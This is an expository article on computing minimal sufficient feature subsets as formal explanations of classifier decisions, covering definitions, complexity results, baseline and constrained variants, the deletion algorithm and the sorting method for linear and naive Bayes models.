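# Computing minimal sufficient feature subsets exactly: when an explanation is provably optimal and unique

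## Sufficient subsets, and what optimal and unique mean

Suppose a bank's loan application form has twenty entries, and its statistical model refuses everyone who has defaulted on a loan in the past year and also has debts above half a year's income. If an applicant meets both conditions, the model will refuse the loan whatever the other eighteen entries are. A set of entries that guarantees the model's decision in this way is called a sufficient subset. Researchers look for small ones because two facts explain a refusal to an applicant better than nineteen do, and the strictest of them want a proof that no smaller subset would be sufficient. The difficulty of finding one depends on the model. For simple scoring rules, a computer can find a smallest subset, with proof, by doing little more than sorting numbers. For deep neural networks, theorists have good reason to think that no method can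 do this for every network in a reasonable time.

A classifier is a function f that gives every possible input one of a fixed set of classes, such as "accept" and "refuse". An input is a list of n features, x = (x₁, ..., xₙ), and each feature has its own range of allowed values, such as yes or no, a number between 0 and 1, or the brightness of a pixel. The instance is the input x whose classification needs explaining. For a set S of features, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, call an input a completion if it agrees with x on S and takes any allowed values elsewhere. The set S is a sufficient subset for x if f(z) = f(x) for every completion z. In Barceló, Monet and colleagues' example, a journal rejects a paper because it runs to more than ten pages in a font smaller than 11 point, whatever the paper is about.

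The set of all n features is always sufficient, because its only completion is the instance itself. Adding a feature to a sufficient subset keeps it sufficient, because the extra feature can only shrink the set of completions. So every decision has at least one sufficient subset, and usually many, most of which contain unnecessary features. Sufficiency depends only on the classifier, so if the bank's model refuses a loan for a foolish reason, the sufficient subset will contain that reason.

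### Irreducible subsets and smallest subsets

Two definitions exclude unneeded features. An irreducible subset is a sufficient subset with no smaller sufficient subset inside it. A smallest subset has the fewest features of any sufficient subset. Recent papers mostly call irreducible subsets "subset-minimal" and smallest subsets "cardinality-minimal". Other names for an irreducible subset are PI-explanation, abductive explanation and sufficient reason, though Barceló and colleagues use "sufficient reason" for any sufficient subset, irreducible or not.

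A smallest subset is always irreducible, since a sufficient subset inside it would have fewer features still. The reverse fails. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, show this with the function "x₁, or else x₂ and x₃". A fourth feature makes the gap plainer. Take four yes/no features, written 1 and 0, and let

f(x) = 1 if x₁ = 1, or else if x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all 1; otherwise f(x) = 0.

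The instance is (1, 1, 1, 1), and f gives it class 1. With only feature 1 fixed, all eight completions have class 1, so {1} is sufficient. The empty set is not sufficient, because (0, 0, 0, 0) has class 0. Therefore {1} is irreducible, and it is also the smallest sufficient subset.

Fixing features 2, 3 and 4 and letting feature 1 vary gives two completions, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 1). Both have class 1, so {2, 3, 4} is also sufficient. Removing feature 2 from the subset allows the completion (0, 0, 1, 1), which has class 0, and removing feature 3 or feature 4 also allows a completion of class 0. So {2, 3, 4} is irreducible, even though it is three times the size of {1}. Of the sixteen subsets of the four features, nine are sufficient (the eight that contain feature 1, and {2, 3, 4}), but only {1} and {2, 3, 4} are irreducible. If class 1 means refusal, feature 1 is a recent default and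 the other three features are minor blemishes, then "you defaulted" and "you have all three blemishes" are both correct explanations for an applicant with all four.

One might expect trouble of this kind only from complicated models. But f is the same function as the rule

3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 3.

If x₁ is 1, the sum reaches 3 whatever the other features are; if x₁ is 0, it reaches 3 only when the other three are all 1. A weighted sum with a threshold is a linear classifier, one of the simplest models in use. The gap in size can also be arbitrarily large. With n features, weights (n − 1, 1, ..., 1) and threshold n − 1, one irreducible subset has n − 1 features, while the smallest sufficient subset has one.

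The gap matters because the standard method produces irreducible subsets. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, start with all the features and go through them one at a time, dropping each one if the remaining features are still sufficient. This takes n sufficiency checks, each of which decides whether one given subset is sufficient. On the four-feature example, if feature 1 comes up first, the procedure drops it, since {2, 3, 4} is sufficient, and then has to keep the other three. If any other feature comes up first, the procedure keeps feature 1 and drops the rest. A random order therefore gives the three-feature answer one time in four, and a user who sees only that answer cannot tell that a one-feature answer exists.

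### Three separate guarantees

A method that returns a subset may guarantee that the subset is sufficient, optimal, or the only answer. Papers often conflate these guarantees, and "optimal" and "only" are each ambiguous.

Optimal can mean irreducible or smallest. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) treats the smallest subset as the "gold-standard objective", but many papers that claim to give a "minimal" explanation prove only that it is irreducible. Some papers mix the two meanings. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) introduces PI-explanations as an answer to which "smallest subset of features" makes the others irrelevant, but its formal definition requires only irreducibility, and its example has PI-explanations of different lengths.

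That example is a university admissions model with four yes/no features: work experience, first-time application, a pass in the entrance exam, and a good grade average. The model is a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence and combines them into a probability, and it admits anyone whose probability is at least 0.5. An applicant with all four features in their favour scores 0.9971 and has three irreducible subsets. Work experience and grades are enough, because the probability is still 0.9057 if the other two features go against the applicant. Work experience, first application and exam are also enough, with a worst case of 0.5642, as are first application, exam and grades, with a worst case of 0.6105. The second of these explanations is correct and has no superfluous features, but an applicant who receives only that one could easily conclude that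 grades had no bearing on the decision, even though both of the other explanations include them.

So uniqueness is worth having, but it comes in a weaker and a stronger form. The pair of work experience and grades is the only smallest subset for the admitted applicant, just as {1} is for the four-feature function, although neither is the only irreducible one. Should an instance have a single irreducible subset, that subset is automatically the only smallest one as well, because every smallest subset is irreducible. And sometimes even the smallest subset has a rival. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva give a model of two whole numbers whose output is 1 unless both numbers are zero or less. For the input (3, 2) either number alone secures the output, and no count of features can choose between them. (An instance can have very many irreducible subsets, which is a subject of its own.)

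Subset size is only a proxy for clarity. The usual argument for small subsets is that fixing fewer features gives a more general statement about the model, which is sensible. But one obscure feature isn't necessarily easier to understand than three familiar ones, and a proof of optimality shows only that no sufficient subset has fewer features.

The most widely used explainers offer none of these guarantees, because they work by sampling. Anchors, for example, searches for a rule on a few features such that inputs satisfying the rule get the same class with high probability. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), that probability must be at least 1 − δ for some tolerance δ, under a particular way of generating random variations. A small share of inputs may therefore satisfy the rule and still get another class, and the search does not rule out a shorter or different rule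 that also meets the threshold.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, measured how much this matters for boosted trees, classifiers that add up the scores of many small decision trees. One of their models classified animals. To explain why it classed a pit viper as a reptile, Anchors returned four facts: no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins. A toad in the same dataset has all four properties, but the model classed it as an amphibian. A provably sufficient subset needed six facts, including that the animal has a tail and no legs. Results were similar across five datasets. On two of them, the Anchors rule failed for some possible input in more than 99% of cases, and on two more in over 80%.

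Those percentages need some care, because the test counts any combination of feature values as a possible input, including combinations that no animal has, and because Anchors guarantees only a high probability that the prediction holds. The toad is stronger evidence, since it is a real row of the data. The samplers also did badly on a narrower test in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025), which used neural networks that classify images and let the omitted pixels vary only within a bounded distance of their original values. Over 100 images per dataset, the subsets from Anchors were sufficient for 25% of handwritten digits, 3% of small photographs (the CIFAR-10 set) and 17% of traffic signs. Those from SIS, another explainer of the same family, were sufficient for 22%, 0% and 6%. The proved subsets were sufficient every time, by construction, but computing them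 took about two minutes for the digits, against half a second for the samplers, and nearly three hours for the traffic signs, against a fraction of a second.

Samples mislead mainly because they can miss the one range of values where a model's score drops. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model of home-loan credit data. A user who looked at the wrong evidence might conclude that one feature alone guaranteed a positive decision, when a small change in either of two others would reverse it.

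### How hard the questions are

Three hours for a traffic sign is a long time, so it matters whether better programming could shorten it or the problem is inherently slow to solve. In complexity theory, an algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, and theorists roughly equate this with being feasible. Trying every subset takes far longer, since thirty features have more than a billion subsets and each subset can have up to a billion completions.

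NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for everything in NP. In coNP, every "no" has such a proof. Checking whether a subset is sufficient is in coNP for any classifier that is quick to evaluate, because a single completion with a different class proves that the subset is not sufficient. For example, the toad proves that the four facts about the viper are not sufficient. Proving that a subset is sufficient means ruling out every such completion, and there is no known way to do this with a short proof for all classifiers.

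Finding the smallest sufficient subset comes down to asking whether there is a set of at most k features such that, for all completions, the predicted class stays the same. Problems of the form "is there a choice such that for all responses ..." make up the class Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma-two-p"). Most theorists believe that the hardest of these can't be solved in polynomial time, even by a computer that could answer any NP question instantly. The problem is easier for decision trees, where one can check sufficiency in polynomial time. A small enough sufficient subset is then itself a short, checkable proof, so the search for the smallest is in NP. Barceló and colleagues proved that for yes/no features, this search takes polynomial time for linear classifiers, is NP-complete for a family of diagrams that includes decision trees, and is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for standard neural networks. A problem is complete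 for a class if it is in the class and at least as hard as every other problem there.

Proving a problem NP-hard shows that a polynomial-time method for it would make P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, equal to NP. The conclusion that no such method exists therefore depends on the assumption that P ≠ NP. Nearly every expert believes this, but no one has proved it; The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still listed the question as unsolved on 28 November 2026. If P did equal NP, Σ₂ᵖ would also equal P, and smallest subsets could be computed in polynomial time even for neural networks. The belief that Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP requires the stronger assumption that NP ≠ coNP, which does not follow from P ≠ NP.

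Other lower bounds in the theory rest on assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP. One of these is the exponential-time hypothesis, which states that deciding whether a formula built from three-part clauses has a solution takes time exponential in the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, as the theory blog Computational Complexity reported. Any running-time bound that relied on the hypothesis has lost its support, but NP-hardness and Σ₂ᵖ-hardness results don't depend on it. A month later, Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes this as settling the algebraic analogue of the P versus NP question, but it does not settle the original.

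The results also concern the worst case in a class of models. Although the general problem is hard, the exact method usually took about as long as the sampling explainers in the boosted-tree experiments above.

### Two origins

The idea entered the study of classifiers in 2018 by two routes, one of them from logic. A prime implicant of a yes/no function is a set of variable settings that forces the output to be "yes", but no longer does if any setting is removed. Logicians had long used prime implicants to simplify formulas and circuits. Shih and colleagues applied them to Bayesian network classifiers, which compute the probability of a class from a network of dependent variables. They translated each classifier into an equivalent decision diagram and read off the prime implicants that match the instance, which are exactly the instance's irreducible subsets. Later that year, Ignatiev and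 colleagues extended the approach to any model that can be expressed as logical or numerical constraints, including neural networks.

The idea also came to machine learning from medicine and criminology, where practitioners speak of pertinent positives and pertinent negatives. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills probably has flu rather than pneumonia. The three symptoms are pertinent positives, and the missing sputum and chills are pertinent negatives. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) applied both notions to neural networks in *Explanations based on the Missing*. Their pertinent positive is a minimal set of present features that keeps the class when the rest are absent, so they test it against one "off" value for each omitted feature (a black pixel, say), not every allowed value.

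A pertinent positive need not be a sufficient subset. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (Artelt and Hammer, 2020) gives the example of a refused loan applicant who repaid the last loan late, holds a second credit card, and has an income below the required minimum. The late repayment and the second card form the pertinent positive, but they are not a sufficient subset, because an income above the minimum would have reversed the refusal.

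## What happens to the features left out

A classifier needs a value for every feature, so anyone looking for small subsets has to decide what to assume about the omitted features. For example, whether a late repayment and a second card are enough to refuse a loan depends on what one assumes about the applicant's income.

Most methods handle the features left out of a subset S in one of two ways. The notation (x_S; z) means the input that takes its values from the instance x on the features in S and from some other input z on the rest.

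- S is baseline-sufficient, for a chosen baseline b, if f(x_S; b) = f(x).
- S is sufficient, as before, if f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every allowed z.

A baseline test runs the model once, whereas a sufficiency check has to cover every completion, and there are infinitely many of those when the features vary continuously. If b is an allowed input, then (x_S; b) is one of the completions, so every sufficient subset is also baseline-sufficient. The smallest baseline-sufficient subset is therefore never larger than the smallest sufficient subset. It is often smaller and, at least in theory, easier to find. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that for standard neural networks the search is NP-complete under the baseline definition, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the predicted class must stay the same under every change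 to the left-out features within a region around the input.

### One classifier, two answers

Three features are enough to show how far the answers can differ. Let each feature range from 0 to 1, let the score be

3x₁ − 4x₂ + 3x₃ − 1,

and let the class be positive when the score is above 0. The instance (1, 1, 1) scores 1, so it is positive. For each subset of features, the table gives the score with the other features at zero, and the lowest score among all completions.

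| Features kept | Score with the rest at zero | Lowest score of any completion |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | −5 |
| {1} | 2 | −2 |
| {2} | −5 | −5 |
| {3} | 2 | −2 |
| {1, 2} | −2 | −2 |
| {1, 3} | 5 | 1 |
| {2, 3} | −2 | −2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 1 |

With a baseline of zero, feature 1 is sufficient on its own, and so is feature 3. The pair {1, 2} is not sufficient, because feature 2 counts against the positive class and feature 3 is no longer there to offset it. The full set is always sufficient.

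Over all completions, only {1, 3} and the full set are sufficient. Feature 2 already has the value that gives the lowest score, so letting it vary cannot lower the score. Letting feature 1 or feature 3 vary can lower the score by 3 points, and the instance is only 1 point above the threshold. So {1, 3} is the only irreducible subset under this definition, and the instance has a unique explanation, whereas the other definition gives it two.

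Suppose a user hears that feature 1 was enough. The input (1, 1, 0) has the same feature 1 and differs from the instance in one place, but it is negative, so the baseline answer is wrong as a prediction about similar inputs. It does show something that {1, 3} leaves out, which is that either feature alone would be enough for a positive decision if the other features were zero. But the user would have to know that the baseline sets the other features to zero.

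The size of the smallest sufficient subset depends on the baseline, a convention that is not part of the model. If the omitted features take the value 0.6 instead of 0, the score with no features kept is 0.2, so the empty set suffices. If the baseline is (0, 1, 0), the smallest subset is {1, 3}. For the same instance and classifier, the smallest subset can therefore have zero, one or two features.

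Some conventions for filling in omitted features are easier to defend than others. For language models, Bassan, Eliav and Gur point to the mask token that many are trained with in place of hidden words, so the model has learned what "missing" means. For models in general, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, replace each omitted feature with its average over the data. They also tried zeros, which changed the predictions more, and took this as a sign that a zero carries information of its own. Their method, SIS, did badly in the image tests described above, partly because it uses a different definition of sufficiency. Those tests let the omitted pixels vary, whereas SIS checks only their average values.

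Any method that uses a baseline has a problem when the baseline already gets the same class as the instance. Carter and colleagues return no subset in that case because, they argue, a default decision has no particular cause in the input. Artelt and Hammer suggest reporting only the pertinent negatives, or forcing some features to stay on.

### The contrastive explanation method

Dhurandhar and colleagues search for pertinent positives by numerical optimisation. They call their procedure the contrastive explanation method. It looks for a vector δ that holds the part of the input to be kept, with every entry between "off" and its original value. For a handwritten digit, off means black. Let t be the class of the original input, T(δ) the network's score for t when its input is δ alone, and R(δ) its highest score for any other class. The method minimises

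c · max{R(δ) − T(δ), −κ} + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖δ − AE(δ)‖₂².

The first term is a hinge loss, which falls as class t's lead over the highest-scoring other class grows, until that lead reaches κ. The constant c sets how much keeping the class matters relative to the other terms. The L1 penalty ‖δ‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries and tends to push small ones to exactly zero, which makes the answer sparse. The L2 penalty ‖δ‖₂² adds up the squares and discourages large entries.

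The last term uses an autoencoder, AE, a second network trained to compress and rebuild typical inputs. It rebuilds unusual inputs badly, so the term penalises a δ that looks unlike real data. When no good autoencoder is available, Dhurandhar and colleagues set γ to zero.

At each step, the solver, FISTA, moves δ a short way downhill on the smooth terms, shrinks every entry towards zero by a fixed amount, and moves any entry outside its permitted range back to the edge of that range. Dhurandhar and colleagues run 1,000 steps for each of nine values of c, multiplying c by ten after any run that never meets the class condition, and keep the best δ from all the runs.

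Anyone can check whether δ keeps the original's class by running it through the network. Every pertinent positive did so on all three of Dhurandhar and colleagues' datasets (handwritten digits, a company's invoices and brain scans). The procedure does not guarantee that δ is minimal, and they say only that the results are "potentially sparse (or minimal)". A neural network's score is not a convex function of its input and has many local minima. A downhill search stops at one of them, and the procedure gives no lower bound on the others.

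Even a perfect solver can select more features than necessary, because the L1 and L2 penalties don't measure the number of features. The problem is convex on the three-feature classifier, so the exact optimum is easy to find. With κ = 0 and c large enough for the class to matter, the score has to reach the threshold, which requires 3δ₁ + 3δ₃ = 1 with δ₂ at zero. Every way of splitting the total of 1/3 between features 1 and 3 has the same L1 penalty, but the L2 penalty is 1/9 if one feature has all of it and 1/18 if they share it equally. So the best δ is (1/6, 0, 1/6), which has two features at a sixth of their strength, although one feature at full strength would be enough.

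The autoencoder term can also make the selected subset larger. On the digits, the pixels chosen with the autoencoder included all those chosen without it, plus others. For one image of a 2, a small piece of the tail was enough to keep the class, but the version with the autoencoder had a thicker tail and much of the curve. That version is easier for a person to recognise but further from minimal. Artelt and Hammer criticise the method for this sensitivity to its penalties and replace it with convex programs for simpler models.

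There is some evidence, though not proof, that the method is useful. Domain experts reviewed explanations for 45 invoices that a network had sorted by fraud risk. They accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives, compared with 88.2% and 86.6% of the positively scored features from two established methods. The difference is one or two invoices. However, the data suited the baseline approach, because the features were events such as "the vendor is on the risky list", whose absence has a clear meaning.

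### Monotonicity and the deletion algorithm

A sufficient subset stays sufficient when it gains a feature. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that this property, called monotonicity, holds for any classifier. Baseline sufficiency is not monotonic. In the table, {1} passes, {1, 2} fails and {1, 2, 3} passes again. Each subset has its own test input, such as (1, 0, 0) for {1} and (1, 1, 0) for {1, 2}, so passing one test implies nothing about the other.

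The deletion algorithm of Ignatiev and colleagues depends on monotonicity. It starts with S as the full set of features and tests them one at a time, each only once. A feature that fails the test stays in S permanently.

In practice, a general-purpose constraint solver often checks whether a feature can be left out. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the solver looks for an input that matches the original on the remaining features but gets a different class. If there is none, the feature is left out. Otherwise it is kept, because the input found shows that the remaining features alone don't guarantee the class.

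The result is irreducible, meaning that it is sufficient but no proper subset of it is. The final S is sufficient because S starts out sufficient and changes only when a check passes. Each feature i in the final S was kept because the current set at that point, S_i, failed the check without i. Since S_i contains the final S, if the final S without i were sufficient, then by monotonicity S_i without i would be too, which contradicts the failed check. Removing any single feature therefore makes S insufficient. Any proper subset of S lacks some feature i and so is contained in S without i, which means that it is also insufficient by monotonicity.

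The proof needs monotonicity twice, once to justify never retesting a feature and once to get from single removals to all smaller sets.

The algorithm guarantees only that S is irreducible, and which irreducible subset it finds depends on the order in which it tries to remove features, as the four-feature function showed. Every irreducible subset T results from some order. If the features outside T are tried first, each can be removed because the remaining features still include T, and after that nothing in T can be removed. Some order therefore leads to a smallest subset, but there is no general way to find that order without solving the harder problem, so people guess. For naive Bayes classifiers, *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs* (2022) reports preliminary experiments with a probabilistic version of the algorithm, in which dropping the least relevant features first gave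 shorter explanations than dictionary order did.

The procedure is older than explainable machine learning. According to *New Polynomial Classes for Logic-Based Abduction* (2011), Selman and Levesque gave it in 1990 for the logical problem of finding a best explanation for an observation. The result depends on the order there too.

Under the baseline definition, the same algorithm can return a subset that is too large. This happens with the three-feature classifier when the baseline is zero and the algorithm checks the features in the order 1, 3, 2. The score is −2 without feature 1 and also −2 without feature 3, so the algorithm keeps both. Without feature 2 the score is 5, so it removes feature 2 and returns {1, 3}, although {1} and {3} are each sufficient alone. The checks on features 1 and 3 failed only because feature 2 was still in the set.

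In this case a second pass over the features would fix the problem, since feature 1 can be removed once feature 2 has been. But for some models no number of passes is enough. Suppose a model with three yes/no features predicts class 1 exactly when x₃ = 1 and x₁ = x₂, and take the instance (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero. Removing feature 1 or feature 2 alone makes x₁ and x₂ differ, and removing feature 3 alone makes x₃ = 0, so each removal changes the prediction. The algorithm therefore returns all three features however many times it runs, yet {3} is sufficient, because x₁ and x₂ are equal when both are set to zero.

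Carter and colleagues knew of this difficulty, and their search continues past the first failure. It masks one feature at a time, choosing the one whose loss lowers the score least, until none is left. Then it puts features back, starting with the last one masked, until the score reaches the threshold again. On the three-feature classifier, it masks feature 2 first and ends with a single feature, which is correct. On the function with x₁ = x₂, masking any of the three features first lowers the score equally, and if the search happens to mask feature 3 first, it returns the full set. Carter and colleagues therefore prove only that no single feature can be removed from the result and that no smaller subset the search visited is sufficient. The number of model runs grows with the square of the number of features.

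### Which inputs count

The meaning of "every allowed z" depends on which inputs are allowed. The strictest reading lets every feature take any value in its range, in any combination, and three other readings limit the inputs. Under any limit that is the same for every subset, sufficiency stays monotone and the deletion algorithm stays correct. Tightening the limit keeps sufficient subsets sufficient and may make others sufficient, because it removes completions that might have had the wrong class. So answers get smaller or stay the same as the limit tightens, but the guarantee covers fewer inputs.

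Requiring the prediction to hold for every possible value of the left-out features is appealing for a safety-critical system, since a single combination that changes the prediction may be the one that occurs. But many of these combinations are unrealistic. A subset of pixels has to guarantee the class for every possible pattern of static in the rest of the image, so it may have to include most of the image. Bassan, Huang and Katz say the definition is commonly criticized because its explanations can be too large to be informative.

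The omitted features can be restricted to a small region around the input, where each may move by at most some radius r. Let the three-feature classifier's features stay between 0 and 1, as before. With r = 0.1, features 1 and 3 can lower the score by 0.3 each, so it stays at 0.4 or above and the empty set is sufficient. With r = 0.2, they can lower it by 1.2 together, which is enough to change the prediction, but fixing either one prevents this, so {1} and {3} are both smallest sufficient subsets. With r = 0.5, the only irreducible sufficient subset is {1, 3}.

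Letting the left-out features vary only within a radius r of their original values suits neural networks, because verifiers exist for this kind of question, although each check is still hard. It also keeps the test inputs close to a real one. But an empty explanation at r = 0.1 means that the decision is stable under small changes, and doesn't show which features produced it. A pixel left out of the subset may well be essential, even though small changes to it can't reverse the decision. The choice of radius is also as much a convention as the choice of baseline.

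The features left out can be limited to values that satisfy known constraints, since some combinations never occur. If a model represents the month by twelve yes/no features, the whole domain includes inputs marked as both March and June. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) excludes such inputs. Its example is a pair of drugs that doctors never prescribe together. In the explanation "drug A was prescribed and drug B was not", the second part is redundant because it follows from the first.

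One example is a classifier that shortlists graduates by which of four courses they took: logic, knowledge representation, probability and artificial intelligence. If every combination of courses is possible, the decision for a student who took all four has two irreducible sufficient subsets: logic with knowledge representation, and knowledge representation with probability. But the university requires everyone to take probability or logic, artificial intelligence requires probability, and knowledge representation requires artificial intelligence or logic. Under these rules, knowledge representation alone is sufficient. More generally, if feature 1 implies all the others, an explanation with n features can shrink to one, however large n is.

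Existing algorithms need almost no change to handle constraints that make some inputs impossible. Gorji and Rubin relabel every impossible input with the class of the instance being explained, so that it can never count as a counterexample, and then proceed as if there were no constraints. Giving the impossible inputs the other class instead would turn all of them into counterexamples and produce the longest explanations.

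*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2023) shows that a shorter explanation is not always better when some combinations of feature values are impossible. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 exactly when feature 1 is 0, and feature 2 is always 1 when feature 1 is. For the input (0, 0), {1} is sufficient, and so is {2}, because feature 2 being 0 guarantees that feature 1 is 0. The explanation {2} holds for every possible input, but it names a feature that the classifier ignores. This can't happen when sufficiency is checked over the whole domain, including impossible combinations, because an ignored feature is then never in an irreducible subset.

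Constraints among the features can also increase the number of irreducible subsets. Suppose a classifier with twenty features outputs feature 20, and feature 20 is 1 exactly when at least ten of the other nineteen are. If all the features are 1, then {20} is an irreducible subset, and so is each of the 92,378 sets of ten features from the other nineteen.

Cooper and Amgoud propose preferring explanations that apply to more of the possible inputs. The explanation {20} applies wherever any of the 92,378 does, so it is the only one that remains. This preference makes explanations harder to check. For a general classifier, checking sufficiency is coNP-complete, while checking that no broader explanation exists is complete for Π₂ᵖ, the class of problems of the form "for every choice, is there a response ...".

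When nobody can write down the constraints on which inputs are allowed, a dataset can be used instead. The allowed inputs are then the rows of a table, and a subset of features is sufficient if every row that matches the explained input on those features has the same class. This works for any model, including one whose internals are secret. Cooper and Amgoud's deletion algorithm takes time proportional to m × n² for m rows and n features. *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, 2025) reduces that to m × n, the size of the table. Finding a smallest sufficient subset is still NP-hard.

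Marques-Silva and colleagues call explanations computed from a table optimistic, because new rows can invalidate them. In one of their examples, with four yes/no features and seven of the sixteen possible inputs in the table, feature 1 alone explains the class of (1, 1, 1, 1). With all sixteen inputs it doesn't, and the irreducible sufficient subsets are {1, 2} and {2, 4}. Cooper and Amgoud show that explanations from a table can also contradict each other. If a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young on milk, and an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs, then a platypus, which does both, must be both a mammal and not a mammal. Explanations that are sufficient over all possible inputs cannot contradict each other, because any input that matched both would need two classes.

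The other substitute is a second model, a detector that judges whether an input is realistic. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) defines a subset as sufficient if every completion that the detector accepts has the same predicted class. Its example is a decision tree that sorts small images into 0s and 1s. Over the whole domain, a set of pixels that guarantees the class "0" for every real digit may still be insufficient, because the tree classifies some picture of a cat with those pixels as a "1". The detector rejects that picture, so the explanation matches what a user would expect. But the guarantee then depends on the detector, which can hide a real counterexample by wrongly rejecting a realistic input.

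Finding an irreducible subset for a decision tree takes polynomial time over the whole domain, but Amir and colleagues prove that it becomes NP-hard when the detector is a neural network. More generally, explaining a model and its detector together is at least as hard as explaining the detector alone.

One could instead weight completions by how likely they are and require that most of them keep the class. Bassan, Huang and Katz point out that this again gives up monotonicity, even for decision trees. To address the problem of unrealistic inputs, Bassan, Eliav and Gur train the network on partly masked inputs, so that such inputs resemble its training data, and have it output a subset along with each prediction. The subsets are small and quick to compute, but training doesn't guarantee that they are minimal, or even sufficient.

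Amir and colleagues also study when a model and its detector can be combined into one model of the same type. This is possible for neural networks and decision trees but, assuming P ≠ NP, not for linear classifiers. A linear classifier divides the inputs with one flat boundary, and relabelling the inputs that a linear detector rejects generally leaves a region with two flat boundaries. The fast exact methods for linear classifiers therefore rely on each feature being free to take any value in its range, regardless of the other features' values.

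## Linear classifiers and naive Bayes: the smallest subset by sorting

If each feature can take any value in its range regardless of the others, the worst case for a linear classifier splits into a separate worst case for each feature. Finding a smallest sufficient subset then only requires computing one number per feature, sorting the numbers, and adding them up until the total gets too large. The short proof also covers naive Bayes classifiers, which become sums of this kind when one takes logarithms.

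### The margin as a budget

A score is additive if each feature contributes to it separately:

s(x) = b + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + ... + gₙ(xₙ).

Here b is a constant and each gᵢ depends only on feature i. In a linear classifier, gᵢ(xᵢ) is weight times value, wᵢxᵢ. Suppose the classifier predicts the positive class when s(x) > 0 and the instance x is positive. Its margin m is then s(x). The worst-case loss Δᵢ is the most the score can fall when only feature i changes, which is gᵢ(xᵢ) minus the smallest value of gᵢ over the feature's range. Δᵢ is never negative, because xᵢ is in that range.

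Now fix the features in S and free the rest. The freed features vary independently, so they can all take their worst values at once, and the lowest score of any completion is exactly m minus the sum of their losses. Therefore:

S is sufficient if and only if the losses of the features outside S add up to less than m.

Each freed feature uses up part of the margin, and for a positive instance the total must stay below the margin to guarantee the prediction. For a negative instance the signs reverse, and the total may equal the margin, because a score of exactly 0 counts as negative.

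*Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) gives the loss for the two common kinds of feature.

- If feature i is a number between lᵢ and uᵢ, the worst value is the lower bound when the weight is positive and the upper bound when it is negative. So Δᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − lᵢ) for wᵢ > 0, and Δᵢ = |wᵢ|(uᵢ − xᵢ) for wᵢ < 0.
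- If feature i is a category, such as a month or a type of job, the model has a table with one contribution for each possible value. Then Δᵢ is the entry for the actual value minus the smallest entry in the table.

The table for categories also makes the month a single feature with twelve possible contributions, so no constraint is needed to exclude inputs that are both March and June.

For the three-feature classifier, with weights (3, −4, 3), the margin at (1, 1, 1) is 1 and the losses are 3, 0 and 3. Only feature 2 has a loss smaller than the margin, so it is the only feature that can be left out. The smallest sufficient subset is therefore {1, 3}, as the table of all eight subsets showed.

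A feature's loss depends as much on its range as on its weight. A feature with a non-zero weight and no bound on its worst side has an infinite loss, so every sufficient subset must include it. Narrowing a range shrinks the loss in proportion, so the choice to set the bounds from the smallest and largest values in a dataset affects the size of the explanation.

### Why sorting is enough

The method sorts the features by loss and frees them from the smallest loss upward for as long as the total loss of the freed features stays below the margin. The remaining features form a smallest sufficient subset.

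The proof is an exchange argument. If a largest set of features that can be freed within the budget lacks the feature with the smallest loss, that feature can replace any member of the set. The swap leaves the size of the set unchanged and does not increase the total loss, so the new set is also within budget and as large as possible. Repeating this for the second-smallest loss, then the third, and so on, produces exactly the set that sorting frees. The extended version of the paper applies the argument to the kept features instead, swapping in the largest losses first.

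Calculating the losses takes one pass over the model and sorting takes about n log n steps, so the method is hardly slower than running the classifier. Barceló and colleagues independently used a similar method in the same year to get their polynomial-time result for yes/no features. They rank each feature by its weight if its value is 1 and by minus its weight if its value is 0. A sufficient subset of size k exists exactly when the top k features form one.

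This also settles the order in which the deletion algorithm should try to drop features. For an additive score, going from the smallest loss upward always leads to a smallest subset. On the rule 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 3 at (1, 1, 1, 1), for example, the margin is 3 and the losses are 3, 1, 1 and 1, so freeing the three cheap features just uses up the budget and leaves {1}. (The total may equal the margin here, because the rule uses ≥.)

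When two features tie at the cut-off, choosing either gives a smallest subset. The method therefore always proves that its subset is as small as possible, but does not by itself prove that it is the only one of that size.

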